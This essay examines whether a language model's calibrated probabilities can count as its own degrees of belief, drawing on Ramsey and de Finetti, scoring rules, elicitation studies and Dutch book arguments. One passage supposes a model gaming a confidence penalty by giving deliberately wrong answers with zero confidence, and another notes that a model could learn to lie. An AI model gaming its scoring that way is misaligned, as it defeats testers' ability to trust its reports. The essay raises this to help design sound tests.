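# Can an AI system's calibrated probabilities be its own degrees of belief? The personalist account of probability applied to machines

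## What a reported probability could be about

The personalist, or subjective, account of probability holds that a probability is a particular person's degree of belief, or "credence", which measures how strongly that person believes a proposition on a scale from 0 to 1. Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and mathematician at Cambridge, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, independently developed the account in the 1920s. Both wrote about human beings. Computer programs now produce many probabilities, which raises the question of whether a machine's output can be a probability in their sense and, if so, whose degree of belief it is.

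Suppose someone asks a language model, a program that continues text, whether a central bank will cut its interest rate at its meeting on 4 March 2027, and the model answers "80 per cent". We can call this figure a reported probability, a term that leaves open whether the figure expresses anyone's belief.

The figure could be an estimate, good or bad, of the objective chance that the meeting will end in a cut, a probability that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Or it could express the program's own degree of belief that the bank will cut. It could also be a statistic about the training text, in which writers perhaps predicted cuts four times out of five in similar conditions, or about the program's past record, in which perhaps four in five of the claims it marked "80 per cent" came true. A program could report either statistic without having any beliefs, just as a printed table can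 give the share of wet days in March.

The three readings differ in what would make the figure wrong. An estimate of a chance is wrong if the real chance is some other number, such as 60 per cent. A report of a belief is wrong if the program believes the claim less strongly than it reports. A statistic is wrong if somebody miscounted. Whether or not the meeting ends in a cut, the outcome would not reveal any of these mistakes.

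The statistical reading is hard to apply to a single dated event because someone must decide which cases to count. De Finetti (1989), in *Probabilism*, the English version of a 1931 essay, gives the example of the death of a man called Tizio, who is a person, a lawyer, forty years old and an Italian. Each description puts his death in a different class, and nothing about the death determines which class is right. Similarly, the March meeting belongs with all the bank's meetings, with its meetings after a fall in inflation, and with its meetings in spring. Someone must judge which of these classes to use before a count is relevant to the March meeting.

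### Ramsey and de Finetti

Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it was not published until 1931, after his death at the age of 26. De Finetti had a complete exposition of his theory by April 1928 and was the first to publish, as Gillies recounts in *The subjective theory*. According to Galavotti (1991), in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*, their one forerunner was the French mathematician Émile Borel, in a 1924 review. De Finetti's best-known paper, "Foresight" (1937), grew out of lectures he gave in Paris in 1935.

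Ramsey was arguing against the economist John Maynard Keynes, who held that evidence and a hypothesis stand in a logical relation of probability, which a capable mind can perceive. Ramsey answered that he perceived no such relation and suspected that others didn't either, since they agreed so little about which relation held in a given case. Keynes's view implies that everyone with the same evidence should arrive at the same number, whereas Ramsey's allows reasonable people with the same evidence to differ. Gillies concludes that, on Ramsey's view, one should speak of Ms A's probability or Mr B's, never of *the* probability. On this view, the evidence about the central bank does not by itself determine a correct figure against which to check the program's 80 per cent.

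Ramsey considered defining a degree of belief as the intensity of a feeling of conviction, but rejected this because the things people believe most firmly often come with no feeling at all. He settled on a causal property of the belief, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". For example, a belief that a train will run is a state of a person that, together with what they want, causes them to walk to the station. If the belief were weak enough, they would stay at home. Ramsey regarded this picture of action as a useful approximation, and he later made it depend less on psychology. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a postscript written in 1929, he treated probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, which is the worth of the possible outcomes weighted by how probable the agent takes each to be. Both versions require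 conduct but not feeling, so neither rules out a machine from the start.

De Finetti is better known for the slogan "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", from his preface to the 1974 English edition of *Theory of Probability*, which the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles reprints with comments. The preface classes objective probability with phlogiston, the cosmic ether, and fairies and witches. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*, argues that de Finetti rejected only the idea that probability is a property of things, though readers often take him to reject probability altogether. Costa adds, against the statistician David Spiegelhalter, that de Finetti did not think probability a convenient fiction either. Spiegelhalter had written that it is useful to act as if probability existed.

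The rest of the preface supports Costa's reading. De Finetti kept the concept of probability and tied it to a person's uncertainty, which might concern the future, a half-forgotten past, or a sum nobody has worked out. He wrote that a person guessing the digits in a table is in the same position whether the digits are random or are the 2001st to the 3000th decimals of π. The decimals of π are fixed, so the uncertainty and the probability both belong entirely to the person guessing.

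His reasons for denying chances go back to the 1931 essay. There he quoted with approval the case of a coin that has already left the hand, so its movement is settled, and of a coin that has landed where nobody can see it. People can bet on both, so probability cannot depend on the outcome being undecided. He concluded that however someone evaluates the probability of an event, "no experience can prove him right, or wrong". But the coin examples show only that people can be uncertain where no chance is at work, which philosophers who believe in chances, such as David Lewis, can accept. They leave open whether there are chances elsewhere, for instance in radioactive decay.

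De Finetti also argued from economy that coherent beliefs already reproduce the frequencies people observe, so an objective probability behind them is unnecessary. *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) objects that he still separates belief from the world and merely reports finding no probability in the world. The paper follows the philosopher Donald Davidson in giving up that separation, and without it, calling probability "subjective" no longer contrasts it with anything. The objection concerns de Finetti's reasons for denying chances and does not affect the question of whether a language model believes anything.

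### Where the two men part

Ramsey opened his essay by saying that he would treat probability as the logic of partial belief, without implying that this was the only or even the most important aspect of the subject. He thought that statisticians who spoke of frequencies might be discussing something else, whereas de Finetti held that partial belief was the only kind of probability.

Ramsey and de Finetti also differed over what gives the notion of degree of belief its content. For Ramsey, a degree of belief is whatever in a person disposes them to act. De Finetti asked for an "operational definition", meaning one based on a procedure for measuring the thing defined. His procedure uses a person's decisions, such as their choice of a fair price, at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. On a strict reading, the procedure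 fully defines probability, so anything that quotes such prices has probabilities.

Berkovitz disputes the strict reading in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*. De Finetti described decisions as a test of opinions that nobody can observe directly, and he worried that a person facing a bookmaker might have reason to hide those opinions. That worry makes sense only if the opinion exists before the bet, rather than being created by it.

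The dispute matters much more for programs than for people, because nobody doubts that people have opinions. A language model will usually give a fair price when asked for one, so on the strict reading it passes the test just by answering, though its prices may still be incoherent. On Berkovitz's reading, and on Ramsey's view, there has to be something in the program for the price to measure.

### What the denial of chances leaves open

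On the personalist account, there are no chances, so the 80 per cent does not describe the world, and every probability is a degree of belief. Because the program produced the probability, it is tempting to conclude that the program believes, to degree 0.8, that the bank will cut its rate.

The problem is the claim that the program produced a probability. On the personalist thesis, if a number is a probability, then it is some agent's degree of belief. This does not imply that every number with a per cent sign is a probability, or that the believer is the device that printed the number. The 80 per cent may be a statistic and nobody's belief. It may also become someone else's belief. An investor who reads the answer and adopts it now believes the claim to degree 0.8, and the probability is then the investor's, with the program serving only as an instrument, like a barometer. De Finetti could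 accept all of this without agreeing that the program has any opinions. Someone who believes in objective chances, on the other hand, could hold that the program has beliefs about them.

So well-calibrated probabilities are not enough to show that a system is reporting its own degrees of belief. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish measuring a model's credences from eliciting useful probabilities from it. Engineers can train a model to attach reliable probabilities to its answers, and these are useful whether or not they express beliefs. Keeling and Street judged it plausible that language models have credences but found the evidence inconclusive. They took credences to be real states that help to cause behaviour, which is close to what Ramsey described in 1926. Economists often use a less demanding notion, on which an agent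 has whatever degrees of belief make sense of its choices. To show that a system has degrees of belief in this sense, its answers and decisions must be consistent enough for an observer to predict some of them from others. Smolin and Wilder (2026) test for this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes for every token in its vocabulary a probability that this token comes next, the token probability. Keeling and Street describe the steps. The program first turns each token of the input into a list of numbers. A stack of processing layers then revises these lists again and again, each in the light of the others, so that the numbers for a word come to reflect the words around it. From the result the program computes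 a score for each possible next token, and it converts the scores x into probabilities p by the formula

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

in which T, the temperature, is a setting that the user or operator chooses. The program then samples: it draws one token in a lottery weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the whole computation on the longer sequence. A full answer is the product of many such draws.

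A token's probability can be confused with the probability that the model reports. Suppose the model has written "The probability is" and the only possible next tokens are "80", "70" and "90", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "80" rises to 0.87. Both 0.67 and 0.87 are probabilities that the numeral "80" will appear, and neither is directly about the central bank. Changing the temperature changes them even though the evidence about interest rates stays the same. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) distinguishes token probabilities from a probability that the model prints as text, which it calls "a separate observable channel".

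Researchers can also ask a yes-or-no question and take the token probability of "yes" as the model's confidence. That number concerns the answer, but it can follow the wording of the question more closely than its substance. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) reports one example. The prompt gave five pieces of evidence about which of several states held, and two of them contained phrases that literally matched state B. The model put almost all its probability on B, while a reference calculation that combined all five pieces with a prior put most of the probability on state A. One example cannot show how common this is, but in this case the token probability seems to reflect phrasing more than an opinion about which state held.

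Training sets the token probabilities. In the first and longest stage, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in an enormous body of text. The statistical reading is strong at the end of this stage, since the model's outputs are estimates of how text continues. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding it for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Its token probabilities no longer estimate how the training text would go on, so "a statistic about its training text" is too simple a description of the finished system. Fine-tuning does not establish that the probabilities are beliefs either. Some of the researchers whom Keeling and Street discuss warn that a model could produce well-calibrated figures by imitating a well-calibrated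 person.

Everything the model computes depends on its context, the text available to it when it answers, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's question and whatever the model has written so far. One context is usually one conversation. Separate contexts share the same weights but no memory. Products that appear to remember a user copy notes from old conversations into the new context. If someone asks the same model the question about the central bank in a hundred fresh contexts, the answers may range from 65 to 90 per cent. The model produces each answer without access to the others, whereas a person asked on two different days can at least notice a change of mind.

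This makes it unclear what the believer would be. Smolin and Wilder list three candidates from earlier work: the trained model as a whole, the model together with one particular context, or a persona, the character whose answers the model produces in that context. The choice already affects how people test models. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree.

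### What to ask of a reported number

A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could yield all of them. Reported probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that 70 per cent of the claims given a probability of 70 per cent are true.

Coherence is a weak requirement. De Finetti imagined a numerologist who gives the number 7 a probability of 9/10 of coming up in a lottery draw and the number 39 a probability of 8/10. To be coherent, the numerologist must give at least 7/10 to both numbers coming up, since 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. A numerologist who does this reasons as legitimately, by the logic of probability, as anyone who thinks all the numbers equally likely. After enough draws, the numerologist would turn out to be badly calibrated. But even a printed table of past frequencies can be well calibrated, so neither coherence nor calibration is enough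 to make a number somebody's belief.

A case that a system has beliefs must answer several questions, and their order matters. For instance, nobody can check a set of numbers for coherence before deciding how to obtain them, and there is little point in asking whose belief a number expresses if it makes no difference to anything the system does.

1. By what procedure did someone get the number: a printed answer, a token probability, a count over repeated answers, or a price for a bet?
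2. Is the number coherent with the system's other numbers? Testers need not wait for the outcomes to find out, as Andrews and Sarkar (2026) show in *Dutch Books for Language Models*.
3. Does it change with new evidence in the way that a belief should?
4. Does it guide the system's choices, as Ramsey's account requires?
5. If it is a belief, does it belong to the model, to the model in one context, or to a persona?
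6. What does a good track record add, if there are no chances for the numbers to match?

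## How to obtain a degree of belief from a person or a model

A person's choices depend on both what they believe and what they want. Someone who turns down a bet on a rate cut may doubt that the cut will come, or may not want the prize. Ramsey had to separate belief from desire using choices alone. He started with one proposition for which he could establish the person's degree of belief without knowing how much they valued anything. He used it to measure their values, and then used those values to measure every other degree of belief.

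### Ramsey's method

The starting proposition must be "ethically neutral", which means that the person does not care whether it is true, apart from any prize that depends on it. For most people "this coin will land heads" qualifies. Take two outcomes, a weekend by the sea and an evening at home, and a person who prefers the weekend. Offer a choice between two gambles. The first gives the weekend if the coin lands heads and the evening at home if it lands tails, and the second swaps the prizes. A person who is indifferent between the gambles believes to degree one half that the coin will land heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* give the algebra. If b is the degree of belief in heads, and S and H are the values of the seaside and of home, indifference means that

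$$bS + (1-b)H = bH + (1-b)S$$

which rearranges to (2b − 1)(S − H) = 0. Since S and H differ, b must be 1/2. Neutrality is needed because S has to stand for the same value in both gambles. For a person with a superstitious fondness for heads, a weekend with heads would be worth more than a weekend with tails, and the terms would not cancel.

We can now use the coin to measure how much the person values other outcomes. We set the value of the weekend at 100 and the evening at home at 0. These numbers are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 that the Celsius scale assigns to freezing and boiling. If the person is indifferent between a concert ticket for certain and a coin toss for the weekend or the evening at home, the ticket has a value of 50. If they are indifferent between a restaurant dinner for certain and a toss for the weekend or the ticket, the dinner has a value of 75. Further comparisons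 can make the scale as fine as needed.

The last step measures the degree of belief in any other proposition, such as that the central bank will cut its rate in March. Offer a gamble that gives outcome B if the bank cuts and outcome C if it does not, and look for an outcome A that the person would just as soon have for certain. Then A = bB + (1 − b)C, so

$$b = \frac{A-C}{B-C}$$

Suppose the gamble gives the weekend if the bank cuts and the evening at home otherwise, and the person finds it exactly as good as the dinner. Their degree of belief in a cut is (75 − 0)/(100 − 0), or 0.75.

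This method does not involve money, but it requires a person who has settled preferences among gambles and ranks them by expected value. Otherwise, a different set of prizes could yield a different number for the same proposition.

### De Finetti's price and his penalty

De Finetti's procedure is shorter because it uses money instead of Ramsey's scale of values. Someone who believes a proposition to degree b and pays x for a bet worth 1 if it is true expects to gain b(1 − x) − (1 − b)x = b − x, so they expect to break even only when x equals b. A person who must name the price before learning whether they will buy or sell the bet therefore does best to name b, because at any other price they would expect to lose money in one of the two roles.

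De Finetti, in *La prévision* (1937), the French original of "Foresight", took it to be "trivial and obvious" that bets reveal probabilities. He was less sure later, as Berkovitz recounts, and because a bookmaker gives people reason to hide their opinions, his later books preferred a procedure with no opponent. The person reports a number q and then pays a penalty of (1 − q)² if the proposition turns out true and q² if it turns out false. For a person whose degree of belief is p, the expected penalty is

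$$L(q) = p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

The derivative with respect to q is −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q, which simplifies to 2(q − p). It is zero only at q = p, and since the second derivative is 2, that point is a minimum. Multiplying out the formula shows the same thing another way:

$$L(q) = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first grows as the report moves away from p. A person who believes in the rate cut to degree 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.16 if they report 0.8, 0.20 if they report 1, and 0.25 if they report 0.5.

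The squares are essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between the report and the truth, the same person would have an expected penalty of 0.32 for reporting 0.8 and only 0.20 for reporting 1, so they would do best to claim certainty. A scoring rule is proper if the honest report has the lowest expected penalty, and the quadratic rule is one of many proper rules.

Berkovitz points out in a footnote that the penalty reliably reveals a person's degrees of belief only if they are coherent. Suppose a person believes to degree 0.8 that the bank will cut and to degree 0.4 that it will not. These degrees are incoherent because they add up to more than 1. The person minimises their expected penalty by reporting 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 0.67, for a cut and 0.33 for no cut. These reports add up to 1, but neither matches what the person believes.

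### What the procedures take for granted

Both of de Finetti's procedures need stakes that the person cares about. A bet for a penny gives people little reason to think. People also sometimes bet for reasons unrelated to belief. The HET Website, a resource on the history of economic thought, mentions someone who backs a horse because he likes its name. An observer who inferred a probability from that bet would credit him with an opinion he never formed.

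The person must also value each unit of money equally, however much they win or lose. For someone with no savings, the value of a sum of money might instead grow as its square root. If they believe in the cut to degree 0.8, a bet that pays 1 if it happens is worth 0.8 × √1 = 0.8 to them, the same as 0.64 in cash, because √0.64 = 0.8. Treating that price as their degree of belief would understate it by 16 percentage points. De Finetti knew of the problem and added constants to his penalty formula to correct for it, but choosing them requires knowing something about how the person values money.

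The person must also have no influence on the outcome. A central bank governor, for example, could bet on an interest rate cut and then vote for one. Someone must also eventually be able to settle the bet, which is one reason de Finetti assigned probabilities only to events that people can verify.

A subtler difficulty remains even with small stakes and an honest bettor. An extra pound may be worth more in one outcome than in the other. Consider a homeowner whose mortgage payments will fall if the bank cuts its rate. If it does not, money will be tight, and an extra pound will be worth twice as much to her. Let m₁ be the value of an extra pound if the bank cuts, and m₀ its value if it does not. Her fair price x balances what she stands to gain against what she stands to lose:

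$$b\,m_1(1-x) = (1-b)\,m_0\,x \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{b\,m_1}{b\,m_1 + (1-b)\,m_0}$$

With b = 0.8, m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 2, the price is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. Her neighbour, who rents and believes in the cut only to degree 0.67, quotes the same price, so no bet on the cut for small sums of money would show that their degrees of belief differ.

Economists call such a price a risk-neutral probability. Nau and McCardle (1991) describe it as the product of probability and marginal utility, the value of a little extra money, and they regard a person's probabilities and utilities as inseparable and to some extent indeterminate. Robert Nau, a decision theorist at Duke University, later argued that this inseparability does little harm. Betting rates are what an observer can see of a person's beliefs, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, can be applied to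 them directly. The observer never needs to find the "true" probabilities, provided that the person has no influence over the experiment and no interest in it for its own sake. This works well for a statistician, who needs figures to calculate with, but is less helpful to anyone who wants to know how strongly the homeowner believes in the cut, since on Nau's view her bets cannot isolate the strength of that belief.

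### Which of these conditions a language model meets

Unlike the homeowner, a language model has no mortgage to distort its prices, but it also has no money and no evident use for any. If an extra pound is worth nothing to it in either outcome, m₁ and m₀ are both zero and the equation for the fair price becomes 0 = 0. Every price is then fair, so we can't infer b from the price the model quotes.

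Testers usually get round this by offering points and telling the model to collect as many as it can. Points are linear by stipulation, which satisfies one condition. But the model may not be disposed to pursue them, because nothing happens to it at the end of the conversation if it scores badly. It can write what a keen bettor would write without having anything at stake. Ramsey's method looks more promising because it needs only preferences, which a system trained to complete tasks or to avoid giving offence might have in some functional sense. Those preferences would still have to be steady enough to support a scale.

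In much of the research on models, the proposition is "the answer I have just given is correct", so the model's influence on the outcome becomes a problem, as it was not for the March meeting. Suppose de Finetti's penalty were applied to a model's confidence in its own answers, and the model did everything it could to minimise the penalty. It could give a certainly wrong answer to every question, report a confidence of zero, and never incur a penalty. A tester must therefore fix the answer before asking for the confidence, or reward correct answers separately.

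### Five ways of getting a number from a model

Researchers have mostly used simpler procedures than Ramsey's. Each of them directly measures something different.

| Procedure | What the tester does | What the number directly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | Asks the model how confident it is | Which figure the model writes in that context |
| "Yes" against "no" | Reads the token probabilities of the two words after a question | How likely one word is relative to the other after that wording |
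| Repeated samples | Asks the same question in many fresh contexts and counts the answers | How often the model gives each answer at the chosen temperature |
| Probe | Trains a small classifier on the numbers inside the model's layers | How well those numbers predict whatever the tester trained the classifier to predict |
| Offered bet | States the payoffs and records whether the model accepts | Which payoffs lead the model to accept |

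Some of these methods are closely related. If a model answers in a single token at a temperature of 1, and nothing else restricts the sampling, the frequency of "yes" over many samples approaches the token probability of "yes". A probe differs more from the other methods because it bypasses the model's answers and requires access to its internal workings.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared several procedures on the same general knowledge and mathematics questions, using five small models of the Qwen2.5 family. When asked for a confidence from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. The researchers also offered a bet in which a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and passing scored 0. Accepting gains points on average if the chance of being right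 exceeds two thirds, and at a confidence of 90 per cent the expected gain is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. Yet when their stated confidence was 90 or more, the models passed 26.8 per cent of the time.

Even two ways of asking a model to state its confidence gave different results. When the models chose among five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", their choices barely tracked their percentages, with a rank correlation of 0.13, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The percentages also had almost nothing to do with how consistently a model answered over ten samples. An overconfident person who always says 95 when they mean 70 would still give higher figures when they were surer. The models' percentages did not keep that order, so no simple correction for overconfidence could repair them.

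The probes agreed moderately with the samples, but Ghosh and colleagues had trained them to predict whether the samples would agree. The researchers also tested a much simpler classifier that used only the words of the question. For general knowledge, it did about as well as the probe in 9 of 11 comparisons at the earliest layer where the probe worked. At that layer, the probe may therefore have been detecting which kinds of question tend to produce inconsistent answers, rather than the model's doubt about the particular question.

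One problem with token probabilities is that they depend on the text before the answer, even when the answer stays the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets, and computed the probability the models gave to the words of each answer after different preceding texts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was right.

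Part of the rise is expected because the answer was the model's own top choice after the second prompt. But the order of the answers changed too. The chance that a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one rose from 0.57, little better than a coin toss, to 0.76. Most of the change in how the token scores compared with the stated ones came from the instruction. Asking only for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, had a large effect by itself. This is probably because a chat model often opens its reply to a bare question with a full sentence, which makes a terse answer improbable however well supported it is. The token probability of an answer therefore mixes the model's leaning towards the answer with its leaning towards that wording, much as the homeowner's price mixes belief with the value of money.

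Other comparisons give similar results. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested small models on ten-choice examination questions, which they answered correctly less than 30 per cent of the time. Their average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above the confidence read off token probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models of similar size reported nearly maximal confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, although probes on the same questions separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* compared the probabilities that a model printed with probabilities derived from the likelihood it assigned to various phrases. In a test on 200 professional texts, the derived probabilities picked the right reading seven percentage points more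 often. Most of these models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, whose stated figures may be more reliable. But Kim and Kang found the effect of the preceding text in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

The comparisons rank procedures by how well they predict correct answers. That is the right test for a user who wants to know when to rely on a model, but it does not show that samples or probes measure the model's beliefs better than its stated percentages do. A measure of belief has to match what the believer believes, even if that belief is badly wrong. If a man is 95 per cent sure of every answer he gives in a pub quiz, his confidence is useless for predicting which answers are correct, but he still reports it accurately when he says he is 95 per cent sure. Conversely, a probe could predict correct answers well even if the model had no opinion for it to measure.

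### Do any of these numbers track a belief?

Keeling and Street divide the problem into three parts. They first claim that researchers mean it literally when they ascribe confidence to a model. These ascriptions can't be shorthand for token probabilities, since researchers ascribe confidence about films and geography as well as about which word comes next. They also can't be shorthand for useful figures that engineers have extracted, because many of the same researchers say they want honest models, and honesty requires a report to match an inner state.

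The second claim is that such states plausibly exist. Keeling and Street set aside a model's own reports as evidence, since training on human text would lead it to talk about confidence whether or not it had any. They give more weight to probes, which can be used to distinguish true statements from false ones by a model's internal numbers. But a successful probe shows only that information about truth is present. They observe that it might also succeed if the model had something like desires about the statements, and the strength of those desires happened to correlate with whether the statements were true. A state that distinguishes true statements from false ones also need not come in degrees.

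Keeling and Street's third claim is that even if models have degrees of belief, the usual measurement techniques may fail to track them. A model's tokens are drawn at random from a distribution, so it is partly luck whether a single answer is 75 or 85 percent. Averaging over many samples removes the luck, but the result then depends on the temperature and the rule for drawing tokens, both of which the user chooses. A user who allows only the most likely tokens can make almost any model look confident. Keeling and Street think that this can be fixed by keeping the temperature at 1, the usual value in training, and allowing every token. But they still see no reason to think that the spread of answers reflects the strength of a belief. The same objection could be made about people, who also give slightly different figures on different days, but there is independent reason to think that people's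 figures reflect an opinion.

A tester needs a rule to get from token probabilities to a degree of belief. Keeling and Street call such a rule a bridge principle, and they reject all three that they try. Suppose someone asks whether the central bank will cut its rate, and the model gives these probabilities to the first word of its answer: "yes" 0.56, "certainly" 0.08, "no" 0.16, "probably" 0.12, and irrelevant words 0.08 in total.

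The simplest rule takes the probability of "yes", 0.56, as the degree of belief, but this ignores "certainly", which also affirms the proposition. The second rule adds the probabilities of all the affirmative words and gets 0.64. The affirmative and negative totals then sum to less than 1, because some of the probability goes to words that are neither. The third rule divides the affirmative total by the sum of the affirmative and negative totals, which gives 0.64/0.80, or 0.8. Keeling and Street object that this treats "probably" as being as irrelevant as "triangle", though it expresses an attitude to the proposition. Counting it would mean combining the probability of the word with the probability that the word conveys, and they see no obvious way to do so. The figures also change when the question is "Is it true that the bank will cut?" instead of "Will the bank cut?", and there is no basis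 for treating either wording as the right one.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, which they revised in November 2025, adopt a version of the third rule anyway. Their proposal is that a model's degree of belief in a proposition p is

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}$$

where as(p) is the total probability of all the ways of assenting after the question "Is it the case that p?", and ds(p) the total probability of all the ways of dissenting. In practice, they suggest, it may be enough to use "yes" and "no". They leave out hedged replies on purpose. Whether a speaker's hedges fit the strength of their belief is a question worth asking, and nobody could ask it if the hedges had helped to define the strength.

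Because the definition excludes "probably", it can miss an increase in hedging. Suppose that weaker evidence moved probability from both "yes" and "no" to "probably", so that the affirmative words had 0.32, "no" had 0.08 and "probably" had 0.52. The ratio would still be 0.8, although the model had become much more likely to hedge. However, the definition can reveal incoherence that de Finetti's penalty hides, because it does not force the degrees of belief in a proposition and in its negation to add up to 1.

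Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal covers only what they call revealed belief and would fail for a model that had learned to lie. It also yields a number for models that, in their view, have no beliefs. They argue that the function of a belief is to be true, so a false belief is defective even if it is useful. The states inside a model that has only been through pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, have the function of predicting text, so a false state that predicts well is not defective. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers may give these states the function of being true and so make them beliefs, though Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters can reward only answers the raters think are true.

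The formula therefore cannot establish that a model believes anything. It gives the strength of a belief once other arguments have shown that the belief exists. Berkovitz's point about de Finetti applies here as well: an operation that defines a quantity cannot also measure it, because its result could never be mistaken, as a measurement can be. If the yes/no ratio after one particular question defines a degree of belief, then the different ratio after a reworded question is another quantity rather than an error. If the ratio is a measurement, it needs the support that Keeling and Street could not find. Hofweber and colleagues suggest where that support might come from by saying that a stronger belief is harder to give up in the face of new evidence. A high ratio does not guarantee this by definition, so tests could show whether beliefs with higher ratios are harder to give up.

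### What pretraining rewards

De Finetti's penalty reveals a person's degree of belief because they minimise their expected penalty by reporting it honestly. Pretraining applies a penalty with the same property to a language model billions of times. One could therefore argue that the model's probabilities may be honest degrees of belief by construction, which would seem to avoid the whole difficulty.

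The premise is correct. At each step of pretraining the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Take the simplest case, with two possible tokens, the first of which comes next in a share r of the relevant texts. If the model gives it the probability q, the average loss is

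$$-r\log q - (1-r)\log(1-q)$$

and its derivative, −r/q + (1 − r)/(1 − q), is zero at q = r. So the logarithmic loss is a proper scoring rule, like the quadratic one.

Pretraining scores a model's forecast of the next token. Suppose the training text includes many articles written before a central bank's meeting, and that 70 per cent of them continue "the bank will" with "cut" and the rest with "wait". The average loss is 0.611 if the model gives "cut" a probability of 0.7, and 0.639 if it gives 0.8. The model therefore does better with 0.7, even if the journalists were too cautious and 0.8 would have been the better forecast of the decision. The bank's actual decision doesn't change the loss on those articles, because the loss is calculated from their text. Similarly, when an article contains the words "an 80 per cent chance of a cut", pretraining rewards the model for predicting the numeral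 "80" and never compares the 80 per cent with what happened.

Forecasting the next token is equivalent to forecasting the event when the text reliably records the facts. In a table of past interest rate decisions, the next token is "cut" if and only if the bank cut, so a good forecast of the token is a good forecast of the decision. Some of what a model learns from such text may well carry over to its answers elsewhere. How much carries over depends on which texts the model treats as similar to the question it is answering, and the loss function does not determine that.

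De Finetti's penalty gives a person a reason to disclose an opinion they already have. In pretraining, by contrast, an algorithm changes the model's parameters to reduce the loss, and the resulting number need not reflect any opinion the model already had. Developers can also penalise a pretrained model's stated percentages according to whether its answers were true, so that the score depends on the facts rather than on the text. Even then, the training would select for percentages that score well, whether or not they express a belief.

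## The Dutch book test for coherence

A tester can check whether several probabilities collected from a model fit together. An inconsistency between the probabilities of a rate cut and of no cut is obvious, but one among dozens of related events can be hard to spot. De Finetti proved a theorem that provides a test for any finite number of events. The tester treats each probability as the fair price of a bet and works out whether somebody betting at those prices could be certain of a profit.

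A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees this profit, and so a loss for whoever quoted the prices. Nobody is sure where the name comes from. Hájek notes in *Dutch Book Arguments* that Ramsey wrote of "a book being made against you" in 1926, and that Lehman reported "dutch book" as bookmakers' slang in 1955. In the philosophers' version, the agent under test posts the odds, as a bookmaker would at a racetrack, and the bookmaker chooses which bets to buy and which to sell.

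### The theorem and its converse

In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a bet with stake S and betting quotient q costs qS and returns S if the event happens. The buyer gains S − qS if it does and loses qS if it doesn't, and the seller's gains and losses are the reverse. With a stake of 1, q is the price. De Finetti's theorem is that an agent's prices for finitely many events allow no Dutch book if and only if a single probability distribution could yield them all.

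Suppose first that the agent has priced every event you can build from the original ones using "and", "or" and "not". The prices come from one probability distribution exactly when they satisfy three rules: no price is negative, a bet that is certain to win costs 1, and the price of "A or B" is the sum of the prices of A and B whenever A and B cannot both happen. Hájek shows how to make a Dutch book against an agent whose prices break any of these rules.

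The arguments for the first two axioms are short. An agent with a negative price for a bet will pay somebody to take it, even though holding the bet can never lose money. An agent who prices a certain winner at 0.9 will sell it for 0.9 and then have to pay out 1, and one who prices it at 1.1 will buy it for 1.1 and get back 1.

A Dutch book against an agent that violates the third rule, additivity, takes three bets. Suppose an agent prices a bet on a quarter-point cut at 0.5, a bet on a larger cut at 0.2, and a bet on either at 0.8. Additivity requires the third price to be 0.7, the sum of the first two. The bookmaker sells the agent the bet on either cut for 0.8 and buys the other two from it for 0.5 and 0.2, so the agent has paid 0.1 more than it has received. If the bank cuts by a quarter point or more, the agent collects 1 on the bet it bought and owes 1 on one of the bets it sold. If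 the bank does not cut, nobody owes anything, so the agent loses 0.1 in every case. If the agent had priced the bet on either cut at 0.6, the bookmaker would have taken the opposite side of all three bets, and the agent would again have lost 0.1.

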